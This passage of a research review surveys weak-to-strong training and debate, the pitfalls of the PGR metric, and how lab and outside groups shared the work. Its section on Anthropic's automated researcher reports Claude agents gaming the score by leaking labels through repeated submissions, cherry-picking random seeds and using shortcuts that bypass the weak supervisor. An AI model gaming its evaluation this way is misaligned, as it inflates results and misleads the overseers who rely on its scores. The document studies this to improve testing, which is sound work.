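| Label filter (*Trust Functions*) | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Label filter (*Trust Functions*) | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | Chess puzzles | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The mathematics result extends weak-to-strong training to problems that need long chains of reasoning. The teacher scored about 4% on the test, yet training on its unfiltered answers raised the student's score from 18.9% to 26.0%, and filtering them added 0.6 points. The student learned by reinforcement learning, and other researchers have found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are meaningless, a problem the Johns Hopkins researchers discuss in an appendix. *DC-W2S* (2026) also applies label selection to reasoning, for reward models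 that grade each step of a biological argument.

In the chess experiment, a student trained on filtered labels from a teacher that solves only 7% of test puzzles beat a student trained on correct labels. The two students trained on different puzzles, and nearly all of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter picked. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The filtered puzzles were easier than average, but random puzzles matched for difficulty did not help the largest student, so it remains unclear what makes the filtered ones better.

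No other group appears to have reproduced the gains from any of these methods. Earlier proposals did poorly when other groups tested them, which suggests that independent replication matters. Guo and colleagues had designed an adjustable version of the confidence loss for images. When Hao Lang and colleagues tested it, it did worse than plain training in four of six comparisons. Jeon and colleagues tried a method by Cui and colleagues that combines several teachers using Bayesian statistics. On ordinary photographs, its student scored 50.0%, below both plain training (66.8%) and AlexNet itself (54.9%). But Jeon and colleagues wrote their own code for the method, so the fault could be in their version.

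### What PGR can hide

Nearly all of these papers report PGR, which can turn a trivial difference in accuracy into a dramatic result. The failed Bayesian method again provides an example. On product reviews, Jeon and colleagues report accuracies of 67.71% for the teacher and 69.42% for the ceiling, a gap of 1.71 points. The student scored 63.23%, which gives:

(63.23 − 67.71) ÷ (69.42 − 67.71) = −4.48 ÷ 1.71 ≈ −262%

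With a gap this small, each percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 58 points. If PGR is averaged across datasets, the dataset with the smallest gap can therefore dominate the result. On their American medical exam, the teacher scored 25.7% and a 7-billion-parameter ceiling model scored 27.6%. Two methods with the same reported accuracy on that exam, 25.7%, have PGRs of 1.6% and −2.6%.

PGR also counts what the student could already do as a gain from the weak labels. In *Trust Functions*, the largest student scored 79.4% on the knowledge questions before any training, while its teacher scored 52.6% and its ceiling was 87.0%. Its PGR before seeing any weak labels would be (79.4 − 52.6) ÷ (87.0 − 52.6), or 78%. The researchers avoid this by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's. By that measure, plain training recovers 87% and filtered training 101%,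 but these percentages can't be compared with other researchers' PGR.

The ceiling is also not a true maximum. Students in the chess experiments exceeded it, because training on correct labels doesn't guarantee the best possible result. Goel and colleagues argue that the true ceiling is higher in general, since the teacher has learned some things that the ceiling model hasn't. In their experiments, average accuracy was 79.2% for the teachers, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the ceiling models, which gives a PGR of 46%. If a question counts as solved when either the teacher or the ceiling model gets it right, the ceiling rises to 89.2% and PGR falls to 33%. But this method overstates the ceiling because it counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin would be right on half of the ceiling model's mistakes, so pairing the ceiling model with a coin would give a "ceiling" of about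 93%.

PGR stops making sense if the teacher is more accurate than the ceiling. Suppose the teacher scores 81% and the ceiling 80%. A student that scores 79%, worse than both, has a PGR of (79 − 81) ÷ (80 − 81), or 200%. A student that beats both with 82% has a PGR of −100%. The teacher could easily outscore the ceiling by chance on a task where all the models are about equally good. EleutherAI avoided the problem by dropping its four saturated datasets. It is safer to publish the accuracies of the teacher, the untrained student, the trained student and the ceiling, along with how much each varies between runs.

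## Can AI agents now replace outside researchers on these problems?

In much of the outside work on weak-to-strong training, a team changes the labels, the loss or the choice of examples, trains a small open-weight student, and checks whether PGR rises. A computer can score each attempt, so this work is well suited to automation. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a group of AI agents had done it far more successfully than two of its own researchers.

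The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for a higher score faster than people can. It is weaker evidence that the methods they found work elsewhere, and no outside group appears to have published a rerun.

### How the experiment worked

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 study in which RLHF taught models to mislead their evaluators. Part of the new project took place in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so it counts as mixed work.

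The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both open-weight models from Alibaba. They differ widely in ability, but each training run took less than two hours. The researchers built three tasks with two possible answers each, and tested the student on familiar and unfamiliar material.

| What the model judges | Training and familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
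|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat responses is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a solution to a maths problem is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program is right | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. These were plain training on weak labels, training only on the labels the teacher was confident about, drawing answers out of the strong model without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task.

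Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the chat task. Each had its own workspace, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a scoring server and got back a PGR, and it could do this without limit. The agents also shared findings and code, and could build on the researchers' implementations of the earlier methods. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best PGR was 0.97. The total cost was about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

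People still had some influence on the search. The researchers gave each agent a short, vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, nine agents soon converged on a few ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human figure, according to Anthropic. More detailed guidance, whether a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, slowed the agents down.

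People proposed research directions, chose the problem and the measure, built the three tasks, tuned the starting methods and looked for cheating. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 454* that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human played, which leaves out a lot of that work.

### One of the agents' methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One that scored 0.78 shows how a student can correct its teacher's labels without seeing the right answers. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values (here, the correct answers) and updating the model used to estimate them. On the chat task it works as follows:

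1. The method asks the untrained strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders of the responses. The difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers shows how strongly the model leans one way.
2. For each example, it records the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average leaning, how much that leaning varies between wordings, and whether the two models agree.
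3. It estimates how often the teacher errs on examples with those characteristics. It has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
4. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's opinion using Bayes' rule, which gives a probability for each answer.
5. It trains the student on these probabilities, replaces the strong model's original opinion with the trained student's, and repeats the estimate. It does this twice.

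Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. On examples like this one, the teacher picks B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The new probability for A is:

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 70%

The student therefore learns that A is probably better, despite the teacher's label. If the strong model had started at 50%, the same formula would give A only 36%, and the student would learn the teacher's choice. The method can correct the teacher only where the strong model already favors the correct answer.

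This idea is close to OpenAI's confidence loss, which also gives weight to the student's own predictions. Several other methods also adapt published ideas. One, called "overlap density", selects examples whose weak labels fit the strong model's internal representations. Theorists had already argued in 2024 that "overlap" examples explain weak-to-strong gains, though Wen and colleagues call the method "alien".

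### Did the methods work on anything else?

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to the maths and coding tasks, changing only their settings. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Its coding score was about twice that of the best earlier method. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for programs than for maths.

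A trial on a commercial model was less successful. The researchers used the EM method and Anthropic's own training system to train Claude Sonnet 4 on preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Sonnet's base model only weakly favored one response over another, so the method had little information for correcting the labels, as in the 50% case above. Wen and colleagues suspect that their prompting was too simple, because they only asked for a one-word choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first.

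Wen and colleagues identify the method tried on Anthropic's production model as the EM method, which scored 0.78, not the method that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* instead called it the winning method when reporting that its effect vanished on that model, and Anthropic's own summary also describes it as the agents' most effective. The trial shows that one good result on small models did not transfer. Nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method on a production model.

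### Shortcuts and unlimited attempts

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one agent ignored the teacher and relied on the most common answer to a question, which was usually right. On coding, agents grouped programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote tests and ran the programs. A real reviewer would run tests too, but doing so defeats the purpose of an experiment about supervisors who cannot check the answer.

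Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the tasks, the agents found new ones. Testing on unfamiliar data did not expose the shortcuts in maths and coding, because the same patterns held in that data, so the researchers used only the chat task for the main search.

The chat task still allowed unlimited submissions, which an agent could exploit most simply by trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.50, and chance typically moves a score by 0.05 in either direction. The best of the 100 will then score about 0.63 even though it is no better than the rest. In an extreme case, an agent picked the model with the best seed, used it to train the next generation of models, and then picked the best seed again.

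The server also leaked answers. An agent can change one prediction, submit again and see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals the correct label for that example. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. With exact scores, 1,001 submissions would reveal all the labels of a 1,000-question test. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

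They acknowledge that the test set effectively became a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The score of 0.97 therefore probably overstates how well the method would do on fresh chat data. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23, and it does not explain the 0.94 on maths, which was not used in the main search.

The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents spent 800 hours inventing new ones and could start from the tuned versions. The method that scored 0.93 also averages the predictions of sixteen trained students. Averaging usually improves accuracy by itself, so a comparable ceiling would average sixteen students trained on correct labels. PGR also counts accuracy that comes from the student's existing knowledge, which favors methods that rely on the student's own predictions.

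A fairer contest would give people and agents the same number of scored attempts and a similar budget. Each side would then choose one method, and the organisers would score each method once on data neither side had used.

### What the experiment took from public work and gave back

Nearly everything in the main experiment except the agents came from public work.

| Part of the experiment | Where it came from | Can an outside group use it? |
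|---|---|---|
| Problem and PGR | OpenAI's 2023 paper | Yes |
| Four earlier methods | Published research | Yes, including Anthropic's implementations |
| Teacher and student | Alibaba's open-weight models | Yes |
| Data for the three tasks | Public question and preference sets | Yes, in the form the agents used |
| Research agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Only on Anthropic's terms |
| Sonnet 4 trial | Anthropic's model, preference data and training system | No |

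Anthropic uses open-weight models for all projects in its fellowship programme, so outsiders can repeat the main experiment. It also released the code, datasets, working environment and tuned baselines. A university group could run its own agents in that environment, or let people compete with them.

A full repeat would cost about $18,000, roughly a fifth of the basic pay in Recchia and colleagues' larger experiment with human participants. Checking a single method would cost much less, since one training run takes under two hours. So cost alone does not explain why nobody seems to have published a repeat in the six months since the release.

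### The August follow-up

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten problems in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents, a stronger safeguard than the April experiment had. The agents outscored ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They flagged 2.4% of 1,601 attempts as cheating, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher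 score by chance. The paper's first version had a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### Do labs now need fewer outside researchers?

AI agents can probably replace outside researchers on problems with a clear score. Most of the outside methods for choosing or correcting weak labels improved on plain training by only a few percentage points. Using agents, a lab can now try many such variations in a week without waiting for a university to publish one. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the hardware for training models, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers.

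Outsiders can get the same savings, at least while labs sell access to capable agents. A small group that could once test five ideas might now test a hundred. Each result would need fewer people both inside and outside the labs, so the balance between them would not necessarily shift.

But much of the outside work had no score to optimise. Researchers recruited people to judge debates, asked whether assistance beats just reading a model's answer, and worked out why weak-to-strong training succeeds. Bowkis and colleagues cite the April experiment as early-stage automation, in which people set the targets and judge what the results mean. They expect agents to invent ideas like weak-to-strong generalization, and measures like PGR, only later.

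AI agents may soon be able to do theoretical work. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), AI systems went from Olympiad-level formal proofs in 2025 to research-level proofs in 2026 that mathematicians took seriously. In weak-to-strong theory, though, the proofs have been less of an obstacle than their assumptions, which real language models often don't meet.

Agents still have trouble weighing evidence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a 2026 study in which about half of the analysed reasoning traces contained untested claims, and the agents rarely revised their beliefs in response to evidence.

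The tasks where agents succeed also differ from the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks and left out hard-to-supervise work, giving scalable oversight as an example. The April experiment, like earlier tests of oversight, used tasks with known answers. Wen and colleagues hope a general solution would let people train agents on work without known answers.

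### Or does outside checking matter more?

Faster research leaves people with more results to check. Wen and colleagues say this is still manageable, because the agents' ideas are understandable and take far less time to verify than to come up with. They expect the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing good tests. But people can understand a method without knowing whether its score is inflated, and Wen and colleagues did not foresee any of the ways their agents would cheat.

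An outside team ran groups of Claude agents on other alignment tasks and had trouble even telling how a run had gone. A typical run produced a couple of hundred submissions, and their language became harder to follow as the run went on. A researcher who knew one of the tasks well judged its run a success but missed that one agent had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to exploit noise in the score. In the team's best run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately and then designed harder tests for themselves.

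Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect such oversights. When agents train on human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Automated reviewers cannot yet reliably replace human ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in manuscripts that had passed automated review.

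Agents can also make some kinds of checking easier. *RECLAIM* (2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun a paper's released code and recover its results. The papers in that test were already known to be reproducible, so the job is easier than checking a doubtful claim. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers who reproduced papers with an agent's help found it most useful for setting up the software and running the code. Rerunning the April code could show whether it gives 0.97 again. But an inflated score would also reappear if the rerun used the same test data, so someone would still have to choose fresh data and decide whether the task measures the right thing.

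Labs can do the checking themselves. Anthropic's researchers disclosed nearly all the known weaknesses of the April experiment, including the failed transfer and the leaking server. But they could report only the tricks they caught, and outsiders with no stake in the result might look elsewhere.

Agents will need more checking if they take on work that people understand less well. Jan Leike, a co-author of the April report, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning models whose actions people no longer understand would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". In the April experiment, people could still inspect the methods and tests, and outsiders have had the materials to do so since its release.

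## How much of the progress came from outside the labs?

Twelve of the 23 main projects, slightly more than half, came from teams with no author at a frontier lab. Six came from labs and five from mixed teams. But 19 of the 23 pursue an idea that a lab published first, usually debate or weak-to-strong generalization.

### Counting the projects

The 23 projects are a selection from those discussed so far. They include the founding proposals for sandwiching, debate and weak-to-strong generalization, all the completed experiments in which people judged a model's work or a debate, and all the projects that trained models to debate. Weak-to-strong research has too many follow-ups to include in full, so the list has one replication, two early theories, one study of hidden failures and Anthropic's automated project. The two studies by Parrish and colleagues count as one project because the second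 used arguments from the first.

This selection probably favours the labs, because it leaves out eight other weak-to-strong projects led from universities or research institutes. It also leaves out three studies, one from Google DeepMind and two from outside groups, that tested debate with model judges but trained no models.

The table lists who paid for a project only where the project's own account or its host organisation makes this clear. In the last column, "used" means a lab later reused the idea or format in its own experiment, and "discussed" means a lab's paper addressed the work by name.

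| Project | Who ran it | Where the question began | Models and data | Payer | Later response from a lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Lab | OpenAI | Images of digits | OpenAI | Used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Cotra, 2021 | Outside | Open Philanthropy | None (a proposal) | Open Philanthropy | Used by Anthropic |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Lab | OpenAI | OpenAI's own | OpenAI | Used by OpenAI |
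| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Outside | OpenAI | Human writers, QuALITY | – | Discussed by Google DeepMind |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Mixed | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic model, public questions | Anthropic | Discussed by Google DeepMind |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Outside | OpenAI | Human debaters and GPT-4, QuALITY | – | Used by Google DeepMind |
| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | Lab | OpenAI | Models trained at Anthropic, QuALITY | Anthropic | Discussed by Google DeepMind |
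| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | Lab | OpenAI | GPT-4 family, public and ChatGPT data | OpenAI | Used by Anthropic |
| Wen and colleagues, 2024 | Mixed | The team itself | Open-weight models | – | Discussed by Google DeepMind |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Mixed | OpenAI | GPT-4-Turbo, QuALITY | – | Discussed by Google DeepMind |
| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | Lab | OpenAI | GPT-4 family, ChatGPT data | OpenAI | None known |
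| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Outside | OpenAI | QuALITY | – | Discussed by Google DeepMind |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Outside | OpenAI | Open-weight models, public data | – | None known |
| Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024 | Outside | OpenAI | Public model, film reviews | OpenAI grant, in part | None known |
| Charikar and colleagues, 2024 | Outside | OpenAI | Public models and data | – | None known |
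| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Outside | OpenAI | Open-weight models | Chinese public funds | None known |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Outside | Open Philanthropy | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, own questions | Open Philanthropy | None known |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Mixed | OpenAI | GPT-4o, fact-checked claims | – | None known |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Lab | OpenAI | Gemini models, private problems | Google DeepMind | None known |
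| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | Outside | OpenAI | Open-weight models, public problems | MATS | Discussed by Google DeepMind |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | Outside | OpenAI | Llama models, QuALITY | – | None known |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Outside | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.5, own statements | – | None known |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | Mixed | OpenAI | Open-weight models, Claude agents | Anthropic | Used by Anthropic |

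The outside share depends on how the mixed projects count:

| Treatment of the five mixed projects | Outside | Lab | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | 12 | 6 | 52% |
| Counted as outside | 17 | 6 | 74% |
| Counted as lab | 12 | 11 | 52% |

Four of the outside projects could reasonably count as mixed. Samuel Bowman, who led Anthropic's sandwiching trial, also co-wrote the Parrish and Michael studies at NYU. One of Charikar's co-authors worked at Microsoft and some of Yang's at Tencent, and both companies build large models. Moving all four to the mixed category would leave eight outside projects. If mixed work then counted as lab work, the outside share would fall to 35%.

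Every project also has equal weight in these figures, so Burns and colleagues' experiments on the GPT-4 family count the same as a student project on small Llama models.

The source of funding is clear for only thirteen projects, and a lab paid some or all of the cost of nine of them. Even groups with no financial tie to a lab usually relied on models that companies had trained. Of the twelve outside projects, six mainly used models that anyone can download, and three used commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

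### Which side led in each kind of work

Two of the three founding ideas came from OpenAI, and the third, sandwiching, began outside a lab. Labs also ran the first large experiments on sandwiching and weak-to-strong training, but the first sizeable debate experiment with human judges came from NYU and Stony Brook University.

Ten of the 23 projects collected judgements from people. Labs ran two of these alone, both on OpenAI's critic models. Four involved both labs and outside researchers, and four came from outside the labs. None of the debate experiments with human judges was run by a lab alone, although OpenAI had proposed debate in 2018.

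Outside groups, including Parrish's team, Recchia's and EleutherAI, published most of the null results and corrections. Labs reported disappointing results too, such as OpenAI's on reward modelling and Anthropic's on its production model. Unlike the labs' results, the outside corrections often challenged the comparison itself, as Recchia's team did with the usual baselines.

Some corrections began more informally. In December 2023, Collin Burns gave a talk about weak-to-strong generalization a few days before OpenAI published the paper. Someone in the audience asked whether the strong model would do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns replied that prompting the untrained model was competitive only for the very largest models. The questioner had anticipated a weakness of PGR that *Trust Functions* later corrected.

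Outsiders developed nearly all the theory of why weak-to-strong training works. Charikar and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 24 May 2024, about five months after OpenAI's paper. In *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) asked whether feedback from weaker humans must degrade a stronger model's abilities, and proved that weak-to-strong generalization is possible in their framework.

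Debate theory is harder to assign to one side, because Irving and Brown-Cohen between them have worked at two labs and a government institute. Research has since expanded beyond the guarantees for honest debaters. Carro and colleagues mention, for example, a 2025 sketch of how debate could support a formal argument that a system is safe, and a 2026 analysis of how much human oversight a debate requires.

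Labs led in training at scale. Carro's team, which has no lab authors, calls Google DeepMind's 2026 study the most notable work on debate training. Wells and colleagues showed that outsiders can also train debaters with reinforcement learning, but they used a smaller model and easier problems.

### What citations and code activity add

In June 2025, AMiner, an index of academic papers, listed 267 citations of OpenAI's study by Burns and colleagues. A citation does not necessarily mean that a paper built on the study. For example, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), a position paper, summarises the result and calls the study very preliminary, but does not test it.

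Many other papers did build on the result. The reference list in Yao and colleagues' 2026 paper alone includes sixteen works whose titles refer to a weak-to-strong method, theory or test. Their subjects include image models, reasoning, trustworthiness and training on human preferences. Sixteen is a minimum, because Yao and colleagues were not trying to list every follow-up. The sixteen also can't be counted as a share of the 267, because some may have appeared after June 2025.

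A random sample would answer the question better. Reading fifty randomly chosen citing papers and counting those that ran a new test or proved a new result would give the true share to within about 14 percentage points. The reader would still have to decide what counts as an extension. *CritICL* (2026) is a difficult case because its title includes "weak-to-strong generalization", but it trains no student on a weak teacher's labels. It finds that seven of the ten most common kinds of mistake are the same in two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 72 billion, and then uses the small model's failures to guide the large one while it answers.

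Activity around OpenAI's code was strongest soon after its release. Within a single year, 18 people reported problems or asked questions, and 20 people proposed 25 changes, eight of which OpenAI accepted, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / weak-to-strong issue stats*. By January 2026 the code had 2,529 stars (user bookmarks), but SourcePulse counted only seven new ones in the previous 90 days. Nobody had changed the code for about a year.

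Papers continued to appear during that time, so the idea has outlasted the code. Stars also measure interest rather than use. EleutherAI based part of its code on OpenAI's, and Goel and colleagues then followed EleutherAI's set-up, so OpenAI's release influenced a project that may never have used the original repository. Counting forks, which are copies people make to change the code, would also miss this kind of influence.

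The environment Anthropic released for automated weak-to-strong research had 279 stars after about three months, according to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*. As with OpenAI's code, the star count does not show how many people ran it.

### Money, computing and advice

OpenAI tried to interest outside researchers from the start. In his talk, Burns recommended the problem to academics because it needed little computing power and resembled ordinary machine-learning research. OpenAI planned to award more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper, along with $7 million in grants. It later moved the prize money into a single programme with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

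OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* programme was worth $10 million. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could receive $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the closing date.

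OpenAI's $10 million grant programme accepted fewer than 2% of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). Oxford's grant paid for a doctoral student's research on the internal workings of language models. It did not directly support any of the three lines of work covered here, but the grant to Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan did. Two awards are too few to judge the programme by, but they show that only part of the money went to weak-to-strong research.

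OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. The research continued, partly because people took it with them. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who were among the OpenAI paper's twelve authors, later co-wrote Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study in 2026. Another author, Pavel Izmailov, announced that he would join NYU as an assistant professor in autumn 2025. He also lists contributions to OpenAI's o1 model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. A count based on employers at the time of publication misses these links.

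Fellowships make the boundary between lab and outside research even less clear. The Anthropic Fellows Program supports researchers who are not necessarily permanent employees. MATS plays a similar role but is not part of a lab.

Governments have become a larger source of support. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which provides research funding, computing and mentorship. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the first round supported 60 projects in eight countries and that total resources exceed £27 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. Granted AI (2026) also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as backers, and reports that the next round offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million for subjects including scalable oversight.

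OpenAI said that its contribution would not influence which projects the institute chose. But a funder can also lead outside teams to study its questions by listing the topics it prefers, and OpenAI's own grants programme listed weak-to-strong generalization first.

The institute also shapes research by publishing problems for others to solve. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the institute's alignment team breaks a broad claim that a system is safe into smaller problems, which different groups can study in parallel through proofs or experiments. Carro and colleagues, who work outside the institute, took up one such problem when they experimented with groups of judges, which the institute had suggested might make debate more reliable.

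Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, appears most often among the philanthropic funders. It paid for the experiments by Recchia and colleagues and supported those by Elasky and colleagues. Open Philanthropy's *University of Wisconsin–Madison scalable oversight research* records a further $100,000 grant, one of three supporting Dimitris Papailiopoulos's theoretical and experimental work.

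Donated computing matters for small teams. Elasky and colleagues received credits from Thinking Machines, an AI company, to pay for model use. In a comment on their work, Julian Michael wondered whether Tinker, the company's training service, would make it easier to train debaters through repeated play.

Labs and outsiders exchange advice as well as money. Elasky and colleagues took Kenton's suggestion about their critic. After Michael criticized their scoring, they also recalculated the results with a measure that gives random guessing a score of zero, and debate still beat the adviser in the same five pairings. The study would have been weaker without this advice, which doesn't show up in an author list.

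### Have labs changed course because of outside work?

The clearest case is Anthropic's sandwiching trial, which followed from Cotra's proposal, though Anthropic might have tested some form of assisted judgement anyway.

Google DeepMind also drew on outside work in its 2024 study, which used NYU's consultancy format as a baseline. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues left out the assigned answers used in earlier debate training at NYU and Anthropic. They explain the difference but don't say that the earlier results led to it, so they may not have been responding to those results.

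In the same 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with two other outside studies, by Arcadia Alignment and by Elasky and colleagues, which had found more limited benefits from debate. They point out that neither study trained the debaters and that the main benefit of debate appears during training. They treat a third outside project, by Wells and colleagues, as concurrent work, so it can't have prompted their own.

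A less certain case is the "overlap density" method from Anthropic's AI agents. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* introduced a measure with the same name, and the agents may have drawn on it, but Anthropic doesn't say where the idea came from in its account of the method. If AI agents do more of the research, outside work may influence labs in ways that nobody records.

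OpenAI's team seems to have kept its plan to use debate and related methods despite a well-known objection, the obfuscated-arguments problem. Under *Introducing Superalignment*, an announcement of the team's work, someone asked whether it would continue with these methods, and a reply apparently from the team said that it would. The writer of the reply did not understand why so many people had changed their minds, since there had never been good reason to expect the methods to work at every level of ability. The team wanted them mainly for supervising automated researchers of roughly human ability, and the objection is less serious for that purpose.

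None of these cases shows a lab changing how it trains or supervises a released model because of an outside result. Labs publish little about how they train their products, so such changes could have happened without a public record. Most of the labs' own studies would show no such effect either, because no scalable oversight method has a documented use in production. CriticGPT may be the nearest exception, since it found errors in ChatGPT's training data, but OpenAI built it without an outside team.

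### Would the work have happened anyway?

Outsiders did twelve of the 23 projects, but the results might exist even without their work. Another outside group might have produced them, a lab might have produced them later, or a lab might already have similar results that it never published.

Labs have published close equivalents of only two of the twelve outside projects. Radhakrishnan's team at Anthropic trained debaters on QuALITY before Arnesen's team did so at NYU, and Google DeepMind trained a proposer and critic at about the same time as Wells and colleagues. Without the two outside projects, the field would probably still have learned that models can be trained to debate. It would have lacked a second set of results in each case, and Wells and colleagues' results showed how badly a critic can mislead a judge.

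Other outsiders could have made several more of these contributions. Three groups were working on theories of weak-to-strong generalization within a year of OpenAI's paper, so the field would still have had a theory without any one of them. The basic replication was even easier to replace. Jeon and colleagues, Goel and colleagues and others have since compared plain weak-to-strong training with the teacher's accuracy, which also tests whether the effect occurs in open-weight models. This suggests that no single outside team was essential, but it doesn't show that labs would have done the work without any outside teams.

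Labs had the means to do much of this work. OpenAI hired people to judge summaries and code, so it could have hired people to judge debates, and any lab could have repeated OpenAI's experiment on its own models. Labs may have had less reason to do the work, especially when the likely result was that a method didn't help. This argument has limits, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published unflattering results about their own methods. It applies better to Recchia's experiments, because a lab that had just reported a ten-point gain from assistance had little reason to spend tens of thousands of dollars finding out whether the gain came from knowledge that people already had.

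A private result would also be less useful to everyone else. If Google DeepMind had privately discovered that short debates don't help people who can read the text, NYU would still have had to discover this itself before designing a better experiment. Outside work that only duplicates a lab's private results can therefore still speed up the field.

The same doubts apply to the labs' main contribution. OpenAI's question about weak teachers had precedents, including a 1998 theorem about classifiers that train each other. Burns said that whether a student can outperform its teacher is a natural question for machine learning, even for people with no interest in alignment. Someone at a university would probably have tested this with language models before long, although not with anything like GPT-4. Debate is a stronger case for the labs, because nobody outside them had published a comparable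 proposal for training AI systems before OpenAI did.

The outside projects that would be hardest to replace are those whose materials or standards other teams later used. Khan, Rahman, Carro and Google DeepMind's 2024 team all compared debate with consultancy, a baseline from NYU. Without it, each team would have needed another baseline, and their results would be even harder to compare. No other group appears to have taken up Guan and Hou's attempt at prover-estimator training or the deception score from Yang and colleagues, so it is hard to say what would be different without those two projects.

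## What would be lost if results, code or models were restricted?

What would be lost depends on what a lab withholds. If OpenAI had never published its papers on debate and weak-to-strong generalization, outsiders would have had little reason to do most of the follow-up studies. If it had published the papers without any code, outsiders could still have done nearly all of those studies. Without any open-weight models, outsiders could not train models, but they could still work on theory and run experiments with human judges.

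### Two results that outsiders cannot rerun

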